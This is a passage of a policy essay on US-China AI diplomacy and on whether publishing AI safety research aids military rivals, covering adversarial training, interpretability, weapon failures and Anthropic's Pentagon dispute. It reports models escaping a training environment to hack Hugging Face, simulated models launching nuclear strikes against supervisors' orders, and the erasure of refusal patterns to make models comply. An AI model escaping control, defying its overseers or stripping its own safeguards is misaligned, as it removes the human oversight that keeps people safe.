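At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start new talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several other models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, went beyond the intended limits of safety tests. The incidents showed that developers in both countries could lose control of their systems,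 though none of these models was a weapon.

Trump and Xi met again in Washington in September. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

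After an accident like the one at the reef, Beijing could use such a channel to tell Washington quickly that it had not ordered the attack. Washington would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel would also have to be working at the time, and the Geneva talks show how easily one can disappear. Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They draw on the experience of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, an existing arrangement for talks between the American and Chinese militaries.

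Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argued in early November that the September measures are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other better. They might reduce the danger of accidental escalation, but they do not change the weapons. The September measures include no means of enforcement or verification, and they would not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between the two.

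Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing this agreement in several ways. In the broadest version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

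The differences between these versions matter for autonomous weapons. If the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, a commander could order an attack and then leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets. A single autonomous boat that returned fire on a routine patrol might not count as a major operation. The broadest version might cover both cases, depending on what "involved" means. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

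Checking it would be difficult in any case. NSCAI concluded in 2021 that states had no feasible way to prove to one another whether a particular weapon was autonomous. Foreign inspectors would need access to the weapon's code at short notice, which no military is likely to allow. Even the code might not show whether a weapon like the Altius is autonomous, because its autonomy depends on its users' rules.

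A remark Bessent made before the Shenzhen meeting is the closest either government has come to sharing safety techniques. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models". This could mean sharing general advice about when to test a model or sharing the tests themselves. RAND warns that developers can also use the tests to make a model more capable.

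Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further and proposes regular meetings at which government experts from both countries would share research on assessing and reducing the risks of AI models. The meetings would not depend on either side making concessions. Washington has shown little sign of wanting to share so freely. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent praised the agreement but said that American laboratories must keep their technological lead over China.

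## The view that the answer depends on the technique

People who take the third position would decide what to publish technique by technique, because safety research includes techniques that would give a rival very different things. Examples are a rule that makes a drone break off its attack after ten minutes and a training method that helps the drone see through camouflage. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give this view some support. They conclude that the trade-off between misalignment and misuse depends on context and has to be studied empirically, because it doesn't follow from the idea of alignment alone.

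### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look at what could go wrong if rival states did safety research together. They identify four risks:

- The work could advance the frontier, making the best AI systems more capable in dangerous ways.
- It could advance the rival in particular and so reduce the leader's advantage.
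- It could expose secrets about other technology. A joint study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks would need details of those networks.
- It could give openings for harm. A partner might hide a flaw in shared software, or use shared computers for something else.

They then look for these risks in four areas of research. One is verification, by which they mean checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. Such a check confirms what the developer already says and rarely teaches anyone to build a better system. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Verification still carries some danger, because inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security, and one side could hide a flaw in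 the checking tool and use it to fake compliance. To address hidden flaws, the authors propose developing the tools in the open and paying people who find faults.

Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules about who reports one to whom. They mostly contain what everyone already knows, so a rival learns little from them. States sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own companies, and the paper gives a Chinese example but treats it as an exception.

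Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A computer cluster bought for safety experiments can also train a weapon's targeting model. Testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, is less of a worry.

Evaluations measure a system without improving it, but they can show others how to improve it. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators look for ways to get better performance from it. They found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Tests for false or biased answers reveal much less about how to improve performance.

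Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, but they don't advise states to avoid any of the four.

Scientists who cooperate visit one another's laboratories, use the same machines and pass on tacit knowledge. Publishing a paper, by contrast, gives nobody access to a data centre, so it is less likely to expose secrets or create openings for harm. It can still advance the frontier of AI and the rival's capabilities, and these risks are harder to contain because every other state can read the paper too.

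The ratings are also of limited use for judging new research. Protocols get good ratings largely because they contain nothing new, and the four areas leave out most of the methods that would make a weapon more dependable, including robust training and interpretability.

### Who can use a published method

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework that deals directly with publication. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a piece of knowledge is more useful to people who want to cause harm or to people trying to prevent it. Its usefulness to attackers depends mainly on whether they would have obtained it anyway and whether they can apply it. Its usefulness to defenders depends on the same factors, as well as whether a good defence exists, how many more people would work on one after publication, and how hard the defence would be to spread.

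Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a fix within weeks and send it out over the internet. Publishing the blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, by contrast, doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

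Suppose a university publishes a training method that halves the number of vehicles a drone misidentifies. A militia with no engineers could not use the paper. A leading Chinese laboratory could, but it might have found the method itself within a few months. The biggest gain goes to a state that can apply the method but not discover it, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Such a state might have a busy drone industry and few machine-learning researchers. China may therefore not be the state that American publications help most.

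Who benefits depends partly on what the university releases. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight is most useful to highly capable groups, code is most useful to less capable ones, and trained weights are most useful to those who cannot afford the training.

The country facing these drones has no equivalent of a software update, but it might study the paper to design better camouflage. Knowledge of a defence can sometimes help people defeat it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could also detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. But the country would need time to develop the camouflage and would have to put it on every vehicle, so the published method probably helps the drones' owner more.

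That result applies to deliberate attacks. The main framework leaves out accidents and military instability, but an appendix extends it to people who use a technology carelessly. The paper points out that a key solution in such cases is to fix the technology itself, and a method that halves misidentifications is such a fix. The framework cannot settle whether this benefit outweighs the help to deliberate attackers, because that depends on how many more drones the state fields once they work better.

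Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same work. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a lot to ask of one laboratory, because if it withheld a discovery and others published anyway, it would lose the credit and change little.

### Methods that train a model

RLHF starts with people comparing two answers to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

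1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point higher, about 73 percent of people are predicted to prefer it. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Related methods replace many of the ratings with written rules. In OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", for example, the model learns to reason about a set of policies before it answers. *Position* points out that rules make a model easier to redirect, because a developer can rewrite them without collecting new ratings.

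RLHF adds almost nothing to a weapon's small perception model, which labels objects and doesn't take instructions. It matters far more for a language model that advises commanders. Before this training, a language model continues whatever text it receives. Afterwards it can answer an officer's question, follow the required format and, if the raters rewarded this, indicate that a report is missing. Officers could also reward it for objecting to unlawful targets, but the method works just as well if they don't. The basic technique has been public since 2017, so researchers could now withhold only refinements.

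Adversarial training makes a model more robust by exposing it to deliberate deception. For each training image, engineers search for the small change that does most to fool the model, and then train the model to give the right answer anyway. In mathematical terms, they look for the model parameters θ that solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where x is an image, y its correct label, δ a change no larger than a set limit, and L a measure of the model's error. The inner part finds the worst change, and the outer part reduces the error it causes.

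Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on ordinary images. In a 2017 experiment with small photographs of ten kinds of object, Aleksander Mądry and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used it to raise a network's accuracy on manipulated images from about 4 percent to 46 percent. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 95 percent to 87 percent. An army that used the method could end up with a drone that is harder to fool but makes more mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it.

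Adversarial training would mainly help a weapon recognise camouflaged targets, although a pattern painted on a real tank is a much larger change than those in the experiment. It would also help prevent accidents that an enemy provokes, for instance by making a drone mistake its own side's lorries for targets. It would do less to prevent ordinary accidents, because civilian vehicles such as tractors aren't painted to deceive neural networks. Developers can train a command model in a similar way on manipulated text, such as instructions to the model that an enemy has hidden in a document it expects to be captured. In both cases the main effect is to make the system more useful in combat.

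### Methods that detect a problem

A perception model usually has to choose among the labels it was trained on. If its training data included no combine harvesters, it may label one a tank. A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each image by how closely it resembles the training data. When the score falls below a threshold, a weapon using the model can hold its fire or refer the decision to an operator. The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence as the score, which is risky because neural networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike any in their training data.

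The outcome then depends on the threshold. Suppose a drone meets 100 enemy vehicles and 20 unfamiliar civilian ones, and would attack them all without the detector. With a strict threshold, it might spare 18 of the civilian vehicles but also 30 of the enemy ones. With a looser threshold, it might spare only 8 civilian vehicles and 5 enemy ones. A commander who cares little about civilians will choose the looser setting or switch the detector off, especially if the enemy has learned to make its tanks look unfamiliar.

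In a command model, a detector could warn staff when a question is far from anything in the training data, such as one about an intercepted message in a rare dialect, so that officers could check the answer themselves. In a weapon, detection acts mainly as a restraint because its immediate effect is to prevent attacks. Careful forces would gain most from published detection methods, though a detector that works well could also persuade a hesitant force to field the weapon.

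Interpretability researchers look for patterns inside a network that correspond to a particular concept, then strengthen or suppress them to see whether the network's behaviour changes. Engineers could use this to check whether a drone's model is reacting to the background instead of the tank, and retrain it if so, or to check whether a command model can tell when it is being tested.

The same techniques can also remove a model's restraints. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusals in 13 chat models with public weights depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. If a military downloaded a model that refused to plan air strikes, it could use this discovery to make the model comply.

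Interpretability may still be too immature to help either side much. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues report that many findings go unused in autonomous systems and other safety-critical applications because nobody can certify that they are valid. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* doubted interpretability's value because "detection is not prevention". Whether interpretability restrains or improves a weapon depends on what engineers do after they find a fault.

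### Proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. For an image-recognition network, a proof might show that no change below a certain size to a particular picture would alter the label. It wouldn't show that the label was right. Bucknall and colleagues judged in 2025 that such methods were severely underdeveloped for machine learning, and inadequate for language models and for complex autonomous systems that interact with people. Better tools for writing proofs would help, but engineers would still need a precise specification of what a civilian looks like.

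The conventional software around the network is easier to specify. Engineers could try to prove that a drone never releases a weapon outside a marked area, after a set time or without a valid code. Such a proof assumes that the drone's sensors report its position correctly, which enemy jamming may prevent. A proof could also show that a command model has no way to send an order without an officer's approval, though not that the model's advice is wise. These guarantees restrain what the systems can do, but proofs can also rule out faults that enemy hackers would exploit, which makes a weapon harder to hijack.

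A test method consists of situations and a way to score the system's behavior in them. Testers might ask a perception model to label vehicles in fog or in scenes from an unfamiliar country. They might give a command model a false intelligence report to see whether it detects the contradictions. An army can respond to a bad score by keeping the system out of service or by training it until the score improves.

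The effect of publishing a test also depends on what the test measures. Training a drone to do well on a test of how quickly it obeys a recall order makes it more controllable, while training it on a test of how many hidden tanks it finds makes it better at finding targets. Bucknall and colleagues similarly think that evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI carries less risk than evaluating the AI models themselves.

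| Technique | Perception model on a weapon | Command language model | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and related training | Almost nothing | Follows instructions and gives usable answers | Improves |
| Adversarial training | Harder to fool with camouflage | Harder to manipulate with planted text | Improves |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Holds fire or asks an operator | Warns staff to check an answer | Restrains, if the user keeps it on |
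| Interpretability | Shows what the model reacts to | Can reveal hidden behaviour or remove refusals | Depends on what engineers do next |
| Formal verification | Enforces limits on area, time and authorisation | Blocks orders without human approval | Mainly restrains |
| Test methods | Reveal misidentified objects | Reveal errors and poor judgement | Depends on what the test measures and how the user responds |

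### What researchers can release

Researchers worried about a method have options between publishing everything and keeping it secret. Full publication, with code and perhaps weights, helps the widest range of readers. If they publish the results without the code, a strong laboratory can still learn that the method works and roughly how. Withholding the code mostly slows weaker groups, and only until someone else writes it.

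Delay can give others time to prepare. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It released the full weights in stages because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that two master's students at Brown University soon built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile. A delay also has to be long enough for others to prepare. A few months might be enough for a social-media company to build a filter for fake text, but not for an army to replace its tanks.

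Researchers can also share their work only with named parties. For a time, Grover's developers sent the larger versions of their model to researchers who asked by email. More recently, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Researchers with a method that prevents drones from ignoring a recall order might share it with allied defence ministries, or even with a rival's.

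American export law makes full publication the simplest of these choices. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict the transfer of many civilian technologies with military uses, but exclude technology and software that come out of fundamental research. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are "ordinarily" published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. According to Louisiana Tech's guidance for staff, the separate rules on arms exports also have an exclusion for research results.

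A university group can therefore usually publish a robustness method without an export licence, even though the PLA can read it. If the group accepts a sponsor's secrecy conditions, the work may no longer count as fundamental research. Sending controlled source code privately to a foreign colleague can also trigger export rules, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Many safety methods are probably not controlled technology anyway, but sharing a sensitive one selectively raises more legal questions than publishing it.

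Companies make their own decisions about what to publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers that have published policies for managing the risks of their most advanced models. Rivals can copy these policies freely because they are public. The policies are mainly about when a company may develop or deploy a model, so they give little guidance on whether to publish a new alignment method.

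It is harder to see what happens to the methods themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum, cites current and former employees who say that some safety research at leading laboratories goes unpublished or is held under a long embargo. This evidence is anecdotal, and the laboratories may have reasons other than fear of military use, such as public relations, lack of time and the wish to keep test questions out of future training data. The post also suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could let companies privately share safety work that they don't want to publish. According to the post's comments, the companies' full agreement is not public.

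### The cryptographic findings of 2026

The AI companies' handling of cryptography is an example of deliberate restraint. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found with the help of a Claude model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one attack that weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another that applied to a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in service.

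On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time they withheld the methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose. They also restricted access to the findings and said that in the first half of 2027 they would finish moving their own systems to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses.

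Secrecy makes more sense for this cryptography research than for most safety methods. The companies found ways to break the old standards, and a reader who learned the details could use them in an attack. Defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing those details. But an engineer has to learn a method for stopping drones from misidentifying tractors before applying it. Secrecy about the cryptography also becomes less important as people move to the new standards, whereas nobody can say when it would become safe to tell a rival how to build a more dependable drone.

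Even so, other laboratories now know from the announcement that there are weaknesses to look for. The companies kept the findings secret but did not propose to stop looking for more. They endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Predicting which methods will help a weapon

Sorting research by technique works only if someone can tell in advance what a technique will be good for. The history of RLHF suggests this is hard. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person to compare pairs of short video clips. A reviewer looking for military uses would probably not have foreseen that the same method could help train an assistant for staff officers.

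Some critics of OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 argued that the model was useless for propaganda because its text was hard to direct, but other researchers had begun to solve that problem before the end of 2019. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge the whole line of work to which a paper belongs. This guards against shortsightedness but makes it harder to approve anything. For example, detecting unfamiliar inputs looks like a restraint today, but a later method might use the detector's scores to choose which pictures to collect for training a more effective weapon.

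Experts disagree even about the effects of methods that have been public for years. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* is a forum post about a language-model design that drew on interpretability research. A commenter on the post knows of no advance of this kind that has contributed to the best models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, defines interpretability more broadly and credits long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, with many fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about what counts as interpretability, but anyone writing a publication rule would have to settle that. The commenter also says that few of these advances last, so past cases are weak evidence of how large the next one might be, which is a reason for caution.

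The military effect of publishing research is easier to predict when the research is closer to a weapon. A rival would obviously value thermal images of tanks, the weights of a trained targeting model or a list of faults in a drone already in service. The effect of publishing a general method is harder to predict because it depends on choices that other people make later, such as where to set a threshold. It may therefore be more practical to restrict particular data, weights and test results than to declare whole techniques safe or dangerous.

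### What secrecy costs safety research

Computer-security researchers have long argued about tools that criminals can also use, such as encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), they have overwhelmingly favoured open research on these tools. The functions that criminals exploit also protect dissidents and journalists, and people need to study a tool to understand and reduce its harms. The paper describes the parallel with AI as limited. A dissident can install an encrypted messaging app, but a civilian under a drone benefits from a better targeting model only if the army that owns the drone adopts it.

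The need for outside checking carries over more directly. Lan and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same model behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods too different to compare. If the two teams had worked in secret, each might have given its government a confident but incomplete account.

Secrecy also makes it easier for companies to hide bad news. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites a 2025 study which found that makers of self-driving cars were reluctant to share crash data with competitors. A company that could cite national security would have a publicly acceptable reason to withhold embarrassing results. Shevlane and Dafoe value openness because it lets outsiders see what laboratories are working on and hold them to account.

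A country that withholds a method bears these drawbacks whether or not a rival is following its research. The benefit depends on how long the rival would take to find the method independently and on whether researchers elsewhere also withhold it. An American rule against publishing would not bind universities in Europe or China, so it would delay a rival only on methods that nobody outside the United States was close to finding.

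## Whether unreliability is what holds autonomous weapons back

The argument against publishing safety research begins with the claim that unreliability keeps some weapons out of service. One way to check this is to look at what armed forces did after their weapons failed in tests or in combat. The record is fullest for the United States, where auditors, courts and journalists publish what they find.

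### American weapons that failed

The US Navy once gave up an autonomous weapon that its officers were reluctant to use. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the 1980s, could fly far beyond the horizon and search for a Soviet warship on its own. By the time it arrived, the warship might have left and a merchant ship taken its place. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that officers hesitated to fire a missile at a target they could not locate. The Navy retired it in the early 1990s without ever using it in combat. By then the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat, so distrust of the missile was probably not the only reason.

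A timing error in the Army's Patriot air-defence system led to the deaths at Dhahran in 1991, when a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and because a tenth has no exact binary form, each count was short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so its clock was wrong by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

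Two weeks before the Scud hit Dhahran, Israeli forces had told the Army that the Patriot system lost accuracy when it ran for many hours. The Army wrote a software correction and meanwhile warned crews about very long running times, but did not say how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the strike. The Army kept using its Patriots throughout the war because it had nothing else that could shoot down a ballistic missile.

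The US Army kept using its Patriot missile batteries after they shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. After the first, a British Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to leave their launchers on standby. Ten days later, a crew saw what looked like an incoming missile and was ordered to ready its launchers. According to Scharre, the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready, destroying a US Navy F/A-18. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised how much crews had relied on automation and called for closer human control. The Army revised the Patriot's software and procedures. Ukraine has used Patriots against Russian missiles since 2023. CNAS attributes decades of American investment in testing to failures like these.

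Recent trouble with drone boats fits the argument better. In a Navy test off California in 2025, one uncrewed boat stalled and another hit it and ran over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon had paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with a company that supplied some of the boats' software. Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems by that same month, had produced only hundreds by then. The Wall Street Journal blamed unreliable systems, but also high prices and slow production.

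The Pentagon could wait for better boats because it had crewed ships and was not fighting a naval war. In 1991 the alternative to an unreliable Patriot was no defence against Scuds. A weapon's failure rate is therefore little help in predicting whether an army will use it, unless one also knows how badly the army would do without it.

### Speed over testing in the 2026 strategy

The January 2026 AI strategy, in which the Pentagon accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment", also made testing easier to cut short. In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials should eliminate. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that isn't set in law. Hegseth also wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and tells officials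 to measure projects by how quickly they deploy.

Two of the strategy's projects come close to autonomous weapons. Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for tasks ranging from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps between finding a target and attacking it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is a departmental policy, not a statute, so in principle it is the sort of requirement the board could waive, though the memorandum doesn't name it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Congress has not passed any law on how reliable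 military AI must be.

The push for speed continued through the year. At the end of September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). About two months later, an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of this proves that the United States has fielded an autonomous weapon it knew to be faulty. Replicator was also rushed, and setting a deadline did not get its boats working.

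The strategy does illustrate that whether a weapon counts as "unreliable" depends on how many mistakes an army tolerates. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong vehicle one time in a hundred. An army that tolerates one such mistake in fifty will field it. An army that tolerates only one in a thousand will not, but it could change its rules and field the same drone without any new research.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the United States was already moving in this direction. Both are at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. Cold War engineers such as Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, set explicit limits on acceptable risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and some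 safety groups have replaced such limits with vaguer standards and justified this by citing competition with China. They expect this to weaken American forces, because an adversary can exploit the flaws in systems that the Pentagon adopted too early.

Their argument weakens the case for restraining a rival by withholding research. A careless government can get a drone past its own review either by improving the drone or by relaxing the review, and withholding research affects only the first.

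### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave reliability as a reason for refusing the Pentagon's request to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using the models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. After the Pentagon made its request in autumn 2025, the company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

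On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

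Hegseth didn't dispute the technical point when he met Anthropic two days before the statement. According to the court's account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He objected to giving a supplier a veto, and said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Soon afterwards he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts.

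Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a clear case of a supplier, rather than a military, holding AI back from weapons because it was unreliable. The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself, and had said that it did not intend to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that any frontier model (one of the most advanced general-purpose models) was inside an American autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about a possible future use. Better reliability might not have settled it, because Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also objected that such weapons lack the judgement of trained soldiers and that the guardrails they need don't exist.

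Doubts about Claude did not keep it out of military operations either. Anthropic says that the armed forces use it for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and the Congressional Research Service cites reports that they used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In those roles, people can check the model's output before anyone acts on it.

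Experiments give some reason to keep people in that position. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 study tested twelve newer models and found that some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Models have improved a great deal since then, and simulations reproduce real crises poorly, but the results help explain why a commander might want a language model's advice without letting it fire weapons.

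In court, the government's side argued that Anthropic's restrictions were themselves a reliability problem. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. An officer who needs an answer may see a refusal as a breakdown, even if the developer considers it a safety feature.

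The California court had reached the opposite result in August on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, and the court found that Anthropic could not access Claude once a national security agency had deployed it.

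Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably take the case because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the government.

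### Chinese doubts about military AI

Chinese military writers have worried about unreliable AI too. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare published between 2017 and 2022. The articles' writers doubted that commanders could trust or understand AI systems, and wanted better standards for testing them. They also worried about collecting and sharing military data, about sensors and communications networks, and about cyberattacks.

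Reliability was thus one obstacle among several, and the study can't show which of them, if any, kept a particular weapon out of service. An engineer who writes about an obstacle may also be seeking money to remove it. The articles also predate the spread of ChatGPT and its successors, so they provide little information about the language models that now interest the PLA.

More recent evidence is limited. In July 2025 an article in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, called for research into the ethics and law of using humanoid robots in war and warned that faulty ones could kill indiscriminately. The PLA also wants language models for its commanders. Neither the article nor that interest shows how many errors the PLA would accept in a weapon.

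The PLA also has less combat experience to draw on when testing its weapons. It last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, whereas Hegseth's strategy lists two decades of combat data among America's main advantages. Chinese engineers therefore have to rely on exercises and simulations, which may leave commanders unsure about a weapon even if it is reliable. Published test methods could reduce that uncertainty, but they would not supply combat data.

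The Communist Party's insistence on commanding the army could either discourage or encourage the use of autonomous weapons. Political officers share authority with military commanders in PLA units, and an organisation run this way might dislike weapons that make their own decisions. But PLA leaders have also complained for years about the "five incapables", a slogan for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their troops or handle surprises. Leaders with so little faith in their officers might prefer a machine that follows instructions from Beijing. If so, research on controllability would be more useful to them than research that only makes a drone more accurate.

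China's diplomatic position leaves room for some autonomous weapons. In a paper for UN talks in 2022, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal systems that act without human involvement from start to finish, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately and can learn to exceed what people expect of them. On the usual reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all of these features, so a drone that chose its own targets but obeyed a recall order would be acceptable.

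### Weapons in Russia and Ukraine

Russia has knowingly fielded an unreliable robot. In 2018 it sent the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank, to Syria for trials. A Russian military researcher later reported that operators had briefly lost contact with it 17 times, and had twice lost it for up to an hour and a half. In built-up areas they could control it from only a few hundred metres away, and it couldn't fire accurately while moving. Russia still announced in January 2019 that the Uran-9 had entered service. Because people drove it by remote control, its record is better evidence of Russia's tolerance for faults than of anything about autonomy. Its formal acceptance also doesn't show that Russian forces rely on it, and it has played little visible part in the war in Ukraine.

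In Ukraine the most common autonomous function is terminal guidance. An operator selects a target on the drone's camera. Software then steers the drone through the last part of its flight, where jamming most often cuts the radio link. Other software compares the ground with stored images so that a drone can navigate without satellite signals. Such drones are only semi-autonomous, and Amodei's February statement likewise refers to "partially autonomous" weapons in Ukraine.

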